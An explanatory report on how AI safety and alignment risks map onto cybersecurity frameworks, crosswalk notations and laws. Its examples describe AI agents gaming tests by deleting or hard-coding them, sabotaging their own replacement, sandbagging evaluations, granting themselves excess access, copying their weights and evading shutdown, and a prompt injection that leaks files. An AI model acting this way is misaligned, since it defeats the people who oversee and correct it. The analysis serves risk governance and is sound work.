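# Mapping AI safety risks onto cybersecurity frameworks

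## What a crosswalk is and what it connects

A crosswalk is a published table or dataset that shows which items in one framework correspond to which items in another. Organisations use crosswalks to find out how much of the work they have done under one framework counts under a second, and what else the second requires. Organisations that already follow cybersecurity frameworks now also have to deal with lists of artificial intelligence (AI) risks, and several publishers have produced crosswalks between the two.

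The row below comes from the Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), which pairs US government advice on generative AI with a privately published catalogue of security controls. A control is a safeguard, such as limiting access rights, that an organisation applies to reduce a risk.

| AI item | Text of the item | Rationale | Relation | Security control | Strength |
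|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GV-3.2-005 | "Engage in threat modeling to anticipate potential risks from GAI systems." | Functional | Intersects with | TDA-06.2, Threat Modeling | 5 |

In this row, GV-3.2-005 is the number of a piece of advice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. It advises organisations, roughly, to think through in advance what could go wrong because of a generative AI (GAI) system. TDA-06.2 is a control under which an organisation does the same sort of thinking about its software. Whoever drew up the row compared the results of carrying out the two items ("functional") and judged that they overlap, but that each includes something the other lacks ("intersects with"). The 5 means that the overlap is moderate, on a scale from 1 (nominal) to 10 (strong) set out in the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping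 (STRM)*.

Under the control, an organisation looks for threats *to* its software, whereas NIST's advice concerns risks *from* AI systems. A team can list every way an intruder might break into a model without considering what the model might do on its own. Much of cybersecurity starts from an attacker, but some of the AI failures that worry safety researchers involve none, so it is unclear how much of these failures a crosswalk can capture.

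### Five kinds of document

Crosswalks join documents that people open for quite different reasons.

A governance framework helps managers decide who is responsible for a system and how much risk the organisation will accept. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is one, and the advice in the row above comes from its companion profile for generative AI. A typical item recommends that the organisation set up a process for retiring AI systems safely, but doesn't specify how to engineer it.

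An engineer looking for specific safeguards uses a control catalogue, a numbered list of controls from which organisations choose. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, groups its controls into twenty families, from access control to supply chain risk management. NIST still updates it and published release 5.2.0 in August 2025.

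NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (CSF) is an outcome framework, meaning it lists results without prescribing how to achieve them. One result is that the organisation has identified and recorded the internal and external threats it faces. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) lists the framework's six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover.

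A threat knowledge base catalogues the tactics and techniques attackers use, so that defenders can learn how an attack is likely to unfold. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains one for attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. In November, NIST (2026) released a related draft for comment, a taxonomy that classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. It is hard to see where a system that goes wrong by itself would fit in that taxonomy.

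Risk lists are for readers who want to know what could go wrong. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community, publishes short lists of serious risks for software developers. A risk repository is a longer list, a database that classifies risks collected from many published sources. Researchers at MIT maintain one for AI.

These kinds can overlap. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin et al., 2025), which presents IBM's own risk list, treats the AI RMF as a taxonomy of risks, like the OWASP and MIT lists. But the differences matter when someone maps one document to another. A row that pairs a risk with a control can mean that the control helps against the risk, but not that the two are the same thing.

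NIST's guide to making crosswalks, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (IR 8477; Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), partly addresses this problem. It advises mappers to choose the type of item from each source that best suits the purpose, and to write down who will use the mapping and why. It also acknowledges that its method provides no way to map the components of a particular technology to catalogued threats and countermeasures. This limitation is a concern because a crosswalk from AI risks to security controls involves a very similar kind of mapping.

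### Six alignment concepts

An alignment failure occurs when an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended, without an attacker causing it. Standards and laws separate safety from security differently, but alignment failures are a hard case under all of them because no attacker is involved. Six concepts from alignment research provide a workable test of any crosswalk. In the examples, an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as editing files or running programs.

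| Concept | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Satisfying the literal objective while defeating its purpose. Researchers call it reward hacking when it exploits a training reward. | An agent with orders to get a program through its tests deletes the tests that fail. |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning a goal that matches the intended one in training and departs from it in new situations. | The coin in a video game always lies at the right-hand end during training; when designers move the coin, the system still runs to the right-hand end. |
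| Scheming | Covertly pursuing a goal the developers did not intend while appearing to comply. | An agent reports steady progress on its own replacement while secretly adding faults that will keep the replacement from working. |
| Evaluation awareness | A model recognising that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave differently or to underperform on purpose. | A model notices that every customer in a database has an invented name, concludes that it is in a test, and takes more care than usual. |
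| Power-seeking | Acquiring access, resources or influence beyond what the task needs. | An agent with the job of tidying one folder gives itself administrator rights over the whole server. |
| Loss of control | A situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. | Operators shut an agent down, and copies they did not know about carry on working elsewhere. |

The table mixes causes, behaviours and conditions. Goal misgeneralisation concerns what a system learned, and it may stay hidden until circumstances change. Power-seeking is something a system does, and it can leave traces in an access log. Loss of control is a condition that involves people as well as the system. Someone using a security framework can easily detect the effect of a failure and miss its cause. For example, the log may record new administrator rights but not whether the agent was scheming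 or had misread an instruction.

A framework has a direct counterpart of one of these concepts if it contains an item with the same meaning. It has a partial counterpart if an item covers some of the causes or effects, and no counterpart if no item does. An item broad enough to cover almost anything counts only as a partial counterpart. For example, NIST advises organisations to have protocols for deactivating a generative AI system when necessary, and the Secure Controls Framework's table maps this advice to a general control about having effective policies for managing AI risk. A company could largely meet that control with good documentation and still have no working way to deactivate the system.

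### Two ways of stating a correspondence

Many crosswalks pair items without saying how they are related. Scarfone and colleagues describe a hypothetical table that pairs an identity governance control from one standard with AC-2, the account management control in SP 800-53. The pairing might mean that the two controls are equivalent, that one helps achieve the other, that one has to come first, or merely that they overlap. Readers must go back to both documents to find out. Scarfone and colleagues use the term "concept crosswalk" only for pairings like this, and note that people use the word "crosswalk" without a consistent definition.

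NIST warns users of its own mappings for SP 800-53 not to assume that two items are equivalent because a table pairs them, and adds that the analysis behind a pairing can be subjective. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, a list of AI RMF crosswalks from contributors such as Microsoft and the Singaporean government, carries a similar notice. It says that listing a crosswalk does not imply NIST's endorsement or mean that either of the paired documents covers the whole of the other.

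For sources with similar kinds of item, IR 8477 offers a more exact notation from set theory. The mapper treats each item as the collection of things it contains and picks one of five relations:

- Equal: A and B are the same, though the wording may differ.
- Subset of: B contains everything that A does, and more.
- Superset of: A contains everything that B does, and more.
- Intersects with: A and B overlap, and each has content the other lacks.
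- No relationship: A and B do not overlap.

The mapper also gives a rationale, which can be syntactic (comparing the words), semantic (comparing the meanings) or functional (comparing the results of carrying out the two items). The choice of rationale can change the result. Version 1.1 of the CSF includes an item on managing identities and credentials for authorised devices, users and processes. NIST's Privacy Framework has almost the same item, with "individuals" in place of "users" and the last few words in a different order. The two items only intersect in a syntactic comparison but are equal in a semantic one, provided that "users" and "individuals" refer to the same people.

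"Intersects with" needs care because it records that two items overlap but not what they share. Scarfone and colleagues recommend the set notation for sources where such rows are relatively few. They also describe a second notation, which records how one item helps achieve another. They explain that software can automatically translate "equal", "subset of" and "superset of" into this second notation, but not "intersects with". In the Secure Controls Framework table, the great majority of the governance rows are marked "intersects with". A few record no relationship, including the row for NIST's advice on factors to weigh when decommissioning a system, one of which is users' emotional entanglement with it.

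The other notation comes from biology, where databases often use different identifiers for the same gene or disease. *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)*, by Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues (2022), proposed a common format for recording which identifiers match, partly because a bad match between disease terms could lead to a wrong diagnosis. Bagehorn and colleagues later used SSSOM to link IBM's list of AI risks with other lists.

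The SSSOM paper recommends relations from SKOS, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) vocabulary for linking sets of concepts. Under W3C's *SKOS Reference*, an exact match means that people can confidently use two concepts interchangeably across a wide range of searches. A close match means they can do so in only some searches. A broad match points to a more general concept, as from "Red Delicious" to "Apple", and a narrow match points to a more specific one. A related match links concepts that are associated in some other, unspecified way.

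"Exact", "broad" and "narrow" match "equal", "subset" and "superset" fairly well, but "intersects with" has no good equivalent. The mapper has to choose between "close", which lets readers treat the two concepts as interchangeable, and "related", which commits the mapper to almost nothing. IBM's entry for hallucination (false output from a model) shows why the choice matters. It gives two related risks from other lists, NIST's "confabulation" and OWASP's "overreliance". Confabulation is nearly a synonym for hallucination, while overreliance is a mistake by the person who trusts the output.

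SSSOM has two further features that would help with alignment failures. Mapping Commons' *The SSSOM data model*, the current specification, requires a justification for every mapping and lets a mapper enter "NoTermFound" to record that the other source has nothing to match. Matentzoglu and colleagues point out that a gap is ambiguous without such an entry. If a crosswalk has no row for scheming, its publisher may have found no counterpart or may never have looked for one.

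### Worked example: the deleted tests

One example is the agent that deletes failing tests so that a build passes. A build is the automated assembly of a program from its source code, and many teams won't release one until it has passed a set of tests. The obvious control is AC-6, least privilege, in NIST's SP 800-53, under which organisations allow users, and processes acting on behalf of users, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. AC-6 applies to the agent because it is such a process.

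A mapper cannot directly compare a piece of behaviour with a safeguard, so they first have to restate the failure as a requirement, such as "the agent must not get a passing build by defeating the tests". They can then compare the requirement and the safeguard functionally, by looking at which cases each would prevent.

Some cases belong to both collections. For example, the agent has permission to change the folder of tests, although its task of repairing the application doesn't require it. Applying least privilege removes that permission, so the agent can no longer delete anything in the folder.

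AC-6 also prevents many problems unrelated to gaming a test, such as a clerk's account that can change system settings or a former project member who can still read the source code.

The requirement about tests would rule out some behaviour that AC-6 would not. Suppose the task is to rename functions throughout a program. The tests use the old names, so the agent needs permission to edit them, and AC-6 allows this. The agent can then use that permission, which any reviewer would have approved, to remove an inconvenient test. Even if the tests are locked, the agent can write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, while changing only files it is allowed to edit.

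So the relation is "intersects with", and AC-6 is only a partial counterpart to the requirement. "Equal" is wrong because each side covers cases the other doesn't, and "subset of" is wrong because AC-6 does not contain the whole requirement. In SSSOM, the mapping should be recorded as a related match with the reasoning written out. A mapper who compared meanings instead of results could defend "no relationship", which is another reason to publish the rationale.

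Finer permissions would help a little. An agent allowed to edit tests but not delete them could still edit a test until it checks nothing. Requiring a second person to approve every change to the tests would catch more, though not the code that recognises test inputs. Least privilege limits an agent to the access its task needs, so refining permissions cannot eliminate specification gaming, in which the agent misuses access it does need.

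### Why overlaps do not chain

Suppose one crosswalk connects an AI risk list to a control catalogue, and another connects the same catalogue to a list of threats. It looks cheap to join the two and get a third crosswalk for free. With overlaps, the result can be worthless. Here is an invented chain, with each item written as the set of cases it covers:

- A, "gaming the tests", from the AI risk list = {an agent deletes tests, an agent writes code that recognises tests}
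- B, "excess access", from the control catalogue = {an agent deletes tests, an employee copies payroll files}
- C, "theft of records", from the threat list = {an employee copies payroll files, a burglar takes a laptop}

A and B share the deleted tests, and B and C share the payroll files, but A and C share nothing. Anyone who trusted a crosswalk that joins A to C through B would therefore look for protection against test-gaming among the measures against burglary.

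In mathematics, a relation is transitive if it passes down a chain, so that A to B and B to C guarantee A to C. Equality and subset are transitive, but intersection is not. W3C is stricter and declares only the exact match transitive, leaving out even the broad match. Mapping Commons' *Applying Chaining Rules* is more permissive. It excludes the related match but treats exact, broad and narrow matches as transitive by default, on the ground that the conclusion will nearly always hold.

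The conclusion we can draw from a mixed chain depends on the direction of its links. If A contains all of B, and B intersects with C, then A and C must share something, because whatever B shares with C is also in A. If A is instead a subset of B, nothing follows about A and C, because the part of B that overlaps C may lie entirely outside A.

Crosswalks from AI risks to security controls tend to run into the second pattern, because an alignment failure is usually narrower than the governance item above it. Scheming, for example, falls inside NIST's broad advice to anticipate risks from generative AI systems, and that advice intersects with the control on threat modelling. A company could therefore apply the control without considering scheming.

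## How standards and laws define AI safety and AI security

Whether an alignment failure belongs in a security framework depends partly on what "safety" and "security" mean. Few standards or laws consistently follow the common rule of thumb that safety is about accidents and security is about attacks, so anyone who relies on it to map risks will misread several of them.

### NIST and ISO

NIST's AI RMF lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, with "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate entries. The chapter that defines them, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), takes its definition of "safe" from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A safe system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". This definition applies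 regardless of cause, so a system that injures someone is equally unsafe whether a hacker tampered with it or it had a bug.

NIST calls a system secure if it preserves confidentiality, integrity and availability through "protection mechanisms that prevent unauthorized access and use". These three properties are the traditional goals of information security. They mean that outsiders can't read the data, nobody can wrongly alter it, and the system works when people need it. NIST gives no ISO source for this definition, but it adapted its definition of "resilient" from the ISO/IEC vocabulary. A resilient system can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes. NIST counts resilience as part of security, although an unexpected event need not be an attack.

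The agent that deletes failing tests can fall outside both entries. It had permission to edit the tests, so there was no unauthorised access, and a faulty build of a photo-sharing app does not put anyone in danger. The closest match is a different characteristic, "valid and reliable". Validation means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for its intended use, and a passing build is poor evidence if the agent has deleted the tests that failed. Goal misgeneralisation also belongs under this heading, where NIST warns about systems that generalise poorly beyond their training. A security team would therefore not find either problem under "secure and resilient". NIST is now revising the framework, so the headings may change.

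ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the general AI vocabulary from the same two bodies, defines a term closer to alignment researchers' concerns. A system is controllable if a human or another external agent can intervene in its functioning. Loss of control is nearly the opposite, but on a literal reading, a system that only another AI could stop would still be controllable, even though people could no longer direct it.

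### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, covers both accidents and attacks. It requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors and faults and, in a separate paragraph, to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance, for instance by corrupting their training data. The second requirement covers only interference by third parties, so an agent that goes beyond its task without outside interference falls under robustness, if the article covers it at all.

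Article 3 of the Act defines a "serious incident" without distinguishing attacks from accidents. The definition covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to outcomes such as death, serious harm to health, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Their providers must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Providers can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Act's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, list possible systemic risks that include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that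 copy themselves. Their passage on cybersecurity mentions accidental model leaks as well as theft, so a definition of cybersecurity that requires an attacker would exclude those leaks.

### California and New York

California's frontier AI law does put theft of a model's weights, loss of control and deception of the developer under one term. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Under the State of California's SB 53 (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

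- Unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration (removal) of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

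A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does certain things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

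California law treats security as part of safety, whereas NIST treats the two as parallel categories. The law counts a security breach as one type of safety incident. It also requires large developers to publish a safety framework covering ten topics, one of which is cybersecurity for unreleased model weights.

The item on weights also does not specify who removes them, so it could cover removal by a foreign spy or by the model itself. A model that copied its weights to an outside server might also fall under loss of control, and under deception if it hid the transfer from its developer. A classification based on attackers would put the spy and the model in different categories.

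But the injury requirement means that a theft's legal status can depend on what happens later. If a spy copies a model's weights in March and nobody comes to harm, the theft is not a critical safety incident. If someone uses the stolen copy in June to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies, the March theft probably becomes one. Earlier versions of the bill were broader. A California Legislature bill analysis describes amendments that limited some categories to incidents that actually result in harm, and *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* identifies the words "death or bodily injury" as one of the late changes. The law does not require injury for deception, so in this respect it is stricter about a model deceiving its developer than about someone stealing the model.

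California's SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control" or distinguish degrees of it, so two companies could reasonably disagree about whether an agent that ignored its operators for an hour and then stopped had been out of control. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed definitions from AI and from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and proposed distinguishing mere deviation from "bounded" and "strict" loss of control.

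The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts the same four-part definition almost word for word. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original bill in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, and the law will take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. California allows 15 days from discovery. Both states require disclosure within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

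Each state also lets regulators accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. This comparison is in effect a crosswalk with legal consequences. In IR 8477's set notation, regulators may approve a federal rule that is roughly equal to the state's or a superset of it, but not one that only overlaps with it.

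NIST's characteristics and the two states' definition of an incident capture different alignment concepts:

| Concept | NIST's characteristics | "Critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Partial: evidence that a system meets its requirements | None |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Partial: performance beyond training conditions | None |
| Scheming | Partial: intervention in systems that deviate from intended behaviour, once someone notices | Partial: deception that subverts the developer's controls |
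| Evaluation awareness | None | Partial: hiding a dangerous ability during a test might qualify |
| Power-seeking | Partial: unauthorised access and use | Partial: evading control or taking weights, if serious harm follows |
| Loss of control | Partial: ability to shut down or modify a system | Partial: only with injury or catastrophic harm |

The entry for evaluation awareness is open to dispute. Suppose a model deliberately fails a test of whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. The developer designed the test to measure knowledge, not to elicit deception, so the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. A regulator would still have to decide whether the test is part of the developer's "controls or monitoring" and whether the failure demonstrates a materially increased risk.

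### The Japanese crosswalk

A crosswalk between two documents can conceal differences even when both use the terms "safety" and "security". In April 2024, Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) and NIST published *Crosswalk 1*, which compares terms in the AI RMF and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. It pairs "safe" with "safety" and "secure" with "security" and puts their definitions side by side, but does not state how the definitions are related.

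NIST describes "safe" as a property of a system, while the Japanese guidelines require businesses not to harm the lives, bodies or property of people involved with AI. Japan's safety principle also includes accuracy, reliability and robustness, which NIST puts under "valid and reliable". A system that fails because it generalises badly is therefore a safety problem under the Japanese guidelines but, at least initially, a reliability problem under NIST's framework.

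Both definitions of security include confidentiality, integrity and availability. The Japanese definition adds that businesses should "always ensure the safe use of AI", so it includes part of safety in security. Under it, measures need only be reasonable given the current state of technology. "Intersects with" is the best label for both pairs, although a mapper who looked only at the headings would probably choose "equal".

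The crosswalk records one gap, the lack of any clear mention of resilience in the Japanese guidelines. In a second crosswalk, from September 2024, the two institutions compared concepts topic by topic and added a column for similarities and differences. NIST cautions that "No differences noted" does not mean there are none.

### One Chinese word for both

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either safety or security, depending on the context. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that the word often blurs the line between the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests elsewhere and a much wider range of concerns, including the cybersecurity of models and the control of politically sensitive content.

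*人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI *anquan* governance by the Chinese research institute CAICT, compares the *anquan* of AI with the older fields of network *anquan* and data *anquan* in a single sentence of its preface. It argues that AI is harder to deal with, partly because its risks take more varied forms and existing management methods fit it poorly. An English translator would probably write "AI safety" but "network security" and "data security", adding a distinction that the Chinese sentence doesn't make.

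Official translations have varied too. TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical AI standards, used "safety" in the English title of its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* but "safety and security risks" in a heading. Version 2.0 uses "safety" throughout. TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released it in September 2025, during the country's annual cybersecurity week. Both organisations come under the national internet regulator, so in China cybersecurity institutions also oversee guidance on issues that other countries often leave to separate AI safety bodies.

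Version 2.0 contains something close to a crosswalk, pairing specific risks with technical countermeasures. Sheehan and Singer report that it addresses loss of human control by suggesting "circuit breakers and one-click control" for use in extreme situations. An appendix adds that humans should keep the final say at critical stages of an AI system. According to China Daily, the framework also warns that future systems might become self-aware and try to break free of human control.

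Loss of control has a direct counterpart among the framework's risks, and power-seeking has a partial one. The countermeasures are weaker. A circuit breaker helps only after someone notices a problem, and it may not reach copies of the system on other machines. It also does not address why the system departed from its instructions. The framework is not binding, though Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into standards faster than the United States does.

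The phrase "loss of control" can mislead readers who are mapping risks. Version 2.0 also warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. That passage is about extremists using AI to learn how to make weapons, and its countermeasure is to leave sensitive data out of training. The AI system may be working exactly as its developer intended. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature. It distinguishes two general senses, one in which something stops working according to rules or people's wishes, and another in which people lose the ability to operate and manage it. Only the second matches how alignment researchers use the term, because a system can break a rule while its operators can still stop it.

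### "Super intelligence" in US documents

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in documents other than statutes. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines SI as whatever the existing statute calls artificial intelligence. The legal meaning is therefore unchanged, and a mapper can confidently mark the two terms "equal".

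Under the order, "superintelligence" (SI) includes an ordinary spam filter, though most technology companies use the word for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. Likewise, an agent need not be superhuman to cause an "SI control incident", the US agencies' new term for significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's limits or oversight.

"Artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence" may not remain equivalent. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* describes existing legal definitions as unchanged "for now". Giella found both terms on federal websites, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Anyone looking for AI requirements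 in government documents now has to search for both terms.

### Three possible dividing lines

Researchers have tried to separate safety from security more cleanly. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes them by intent, defining safety as protecting people from unintentional harm and security as protecting against intentional harm. A second approach uses the direction of harm, with security protecting the system from the world and safety doing the reverse. A third, which NIST's definitions largely follow, uses what is being protected. Security covers confidentiality, integrity and availability, while safety covers life, health, property and the environment.

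These distinctions are hard to apply in three cases. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, and an AI assistant that reads the email sends its user's private files to the attacker. In reward hacking, the coding agent deletes failing tests, this time to earn a training reward. In self-copying, a model sends its own weights to an outside server without permission.

| Case | Intent | Direction of harm | Property at stake |
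|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Security: an attacker wrote the instructions | Both: the attacker subverts the assistant, which then harms its user | Security: the files lose their confidentiality |
| Reward hacking | Safety: there is no attacker | Depends on what counts as the system | Unclear: the tests lose their integrity, but the agent had access |
| Self-copying | Depends on whether the model counts as an adversary | Both: the developer loses its model, and a copy is at large | Security: the weights lose their confidentiality |

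Intent matters most in choosing a defence. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) points out that measures that reduce accidental harm may still fail against deliberate attacks. An attacker will try thousands of wordings to find one that defeats a model's refusals, even if it is so odd that an ordinary user may never come across it. A test that samples ordinary use can therefore make a defence look much better than it is.

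Intent works less well for classifying harms. The same paper observes that an attack can produce the behaviour that safety measures exist to prevent. The prompt-injected assistant can't reliably tell its user's instructions from other text, and this weakness exists even without an attacker. A harmless manual that includes the words "now delete the previous version" could trigger it. An engineer would fix both problems in much the same way, but would have to classify one as a security problem and the other as a safety problem.

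Self-copying is harder to classify. To classify it as a security incident based on intent, an investigator has to conclude that the model meant to escape, and a transfer log isn't enough evidence for that. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* places harm from a system's internal properties under safety, so investigators don't have to guess the model's purpose. However, a deliberate escape then counts as an accident, even if the model worked around every safeguard.

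Whether a harm counts as harm from the system or harm to it depends on where the mapper draws the system's boundary. The deleted tests are harm from the system if the system is only the coding agent, but if the system is the company's whole process for producing software, they are harm to the system caused by one of its parts. A company that gives agents access to its internal tools will often face this ambiguity.

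Classifying events by the property at stake is practical because an investigator can often establish that files leaked or that tests changed without knowing why. It also allows one event to have several labels. If the prompt-injected assistant switched off a hospital's ventilation instead of sending files, the attack would threaten both the system's integrity and human life.

This approach leaves gaps. In the reward-hacking case, NIST's wording about unauthorised access doesn't clearly apply, and if the program is a hobbyist's game, safety isn't at risk either. The three traditional security properties also don't include the ability to stop a system. Availability means keeping a system running for the people who need it, but an escaped copy is a problem because it keeps running when nobody wants it to. Anyone mapping these risks would have to add controllability, as ISO/IEC 22989 does.

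Classifying risks by the property at stake is the most workable of the three approaches for crosswalks, provided that the mapper adds controllability and records the cause in a separate column. It is more useful for that column to record whether the source of the harm adapts to the defences than whether it was an attacker or an accident. A scheming model, unlike a system with a misgeneralised goal, might search for gaps in its monitoring, so a developer would have to test safeguards against the model much as it tests them against a human intruder.

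## NIST's crosswalks for the AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released the *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF) in January 2023 for voluntary use, to help organisations manage the risks that AI poses to individuals, organisations and society. It sorts its recommended activities into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Most crosswalks from the framework therefore compare one list of activities with another, and have no obvious place for a specific way an AI system can fail.

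### The four functions and two ISO standards

ISO/IEC 23894 is an international standard on managing AI risks, modelled on ISO 31000, a more general risk management standard. NIST published a first crosswalk between ISO/IEC 23894 and the AI RMF in January 2023. INCITS/AI, a US AI standards committee, supplied a revised one in August 2025. The revised crosswalk on NIST's site gives a one-line definition of each AI RMF function and lists the corresponding clauses of the standard, but does not state how the clauses and the function are related.

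| Function | What it involves | Some of the clauses paired with it |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Building a culture of risk management | Leadership and commitment; allocating resources |
| Map | Understanding the context and identifying the risks related to it | Defining the scope; identification of risk sources |
| Measure | Assessing, analysing or tracking those risks | Assessment of likelihood; identification of controls |
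| Manage | Prioritising the risks and acting on them | Selection of risk treatment options; monitoring and review |

Every entry describes something an organisation does rather than something that could go wrong. Suppose a software company applies both documents to its coding agent. Under Map, and under "identification of risk sources" in the standard, staff write down ways the agent might cause harm. If nobody thinks of the agent deleting failing tests, the company can carry out every later step in both documents, including estimating likelihood and choosing responses, without considering that risk.

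The crosswalk is equally accurate in both cases. It lists no match in the standard for specification gaming or the other five alignment concepts because none of them was among the items compared.

The crosswalk lists one clause, on communication and consultation, as having no match in the AI RMF. This gap is debatable, because the same document pairs the Govern function with another clause called "Establishing communication and consultation".

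INCITS/AI also supplied a crosswalk for ISO/IEC 42005, a standard on assessing how an AI system might affect people and society. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* is more detailed. It goes through the 19 categories in the four functions and puts a dash where the standard has no match. Eight categories have a dash, including all four under Manage, which makes sense because an impact assessment describes possible consequences and leaves the response to others. But NIST's advice on deactivating a system comes under Manage, so a company can't count a finished impact assessment as progress towards being able to stop its agent.

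The closest entry to an alignment failure in this crosswalk is a clause on "AI system failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is paired with Map's category on impacts. The clause could cover all six alignment concepts, but it is so broad that an assessor would still have to think of them, so it is at best a partial counterpart of each.

### The twelve risks in the Generative AI Profile

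NIST does list specific risks in a companion document. A profile adapts the AI RMF to a particular setting or technology, and the one for generative AI, AI 600-1 for short, came out in July 2024 as NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). It covers twelve risks, and a footnote suggests one way to group them:

- **Malfunction:** confabulation; dangerous, violent or hateful content; harmful bias or homogenisation; value chain and component integration (such as poorly vetted data or software from suppliers).
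- **Misuse by people:** information or capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; human-AI configuration; information integrity; information security; obscene, degrading or abusive content.
- **Effects on society:** environmental impacts; intellectual property.
- **All three groups:** data privacy.

Neither misalignment nor loss of control is on the list, even under malfunction. Three of the risks come close to an alignment concept:

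- Confabulation includes a model falsely claiming to be human, and NIST describes the extent to which models can deceive people as an emerging area of study. A scheming model also deceives people, but it does so in pursuit of a goal, whereas confabulation needs no goal at all.
- Information security includes the automation of hacking. A power-seeking agent might hack a server to get more access, although NIST's discussion is mostly about AI helping human attackers.
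- Human-AI configuration includes over-reliance. People who defer to a system for long enough may lose the ability to correct it.

The footnote puts human-AI configuration under misuse, which is odd because NIST's definition is mainly about people trusting AI too much, trusting it too little or becoming attached to it. An earlier draft defined the category much more broadly.

### What NIST removed from "Human-AI Configuration"

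The public draft, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), came out in April 2024, three months before the final version. Its definition of human-AI configuration included three things that NIST later removed:

- "misalignment or mis-specification of goals and/or desired outcomes";
- "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems", which might result from their programming or from "anticipated human validation";
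- abuse, misuse and unsafe repurposing by humans.

NIST also shortened the fuller description later in the document. It removed the draft's warning that developers or users could accidentally mis-specify a system's goals or rewards, so that the model would not operate as intended. It also removed an account of an experiment in which researchers taught a model to give deceptive outputs and found that standard safety techniques did not correct it. The draft described deception as an emerging field, and a similar remark appears in the final text under confabulation.

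These changes affect how well the risk list covers the alignment concepts:

| Concept | April 2024 draft | July 2024 final version |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Partial: mis-specified goals or rewards | None |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Partial: misalignment of goals, with no mention of training | None |
| Scheming | Partial: deceptive or obfuscating behaviour | Partial: people deceived by false output |
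| Evaluation awareness | Partial: behaviour shaped by "anticipated human validation" | None |
| Power-seeking | Partial: automated hacking | Partial: automated hacking |
| Loss of control | Partial: over-reliance | Partial: over-reliance |

The draft's entry for evaluation awareness is the most doubtful, because "anticipated human validation" could mean either that a system behaves differently when it expects a person to check its work or that it says whatever it expects people to approve of.

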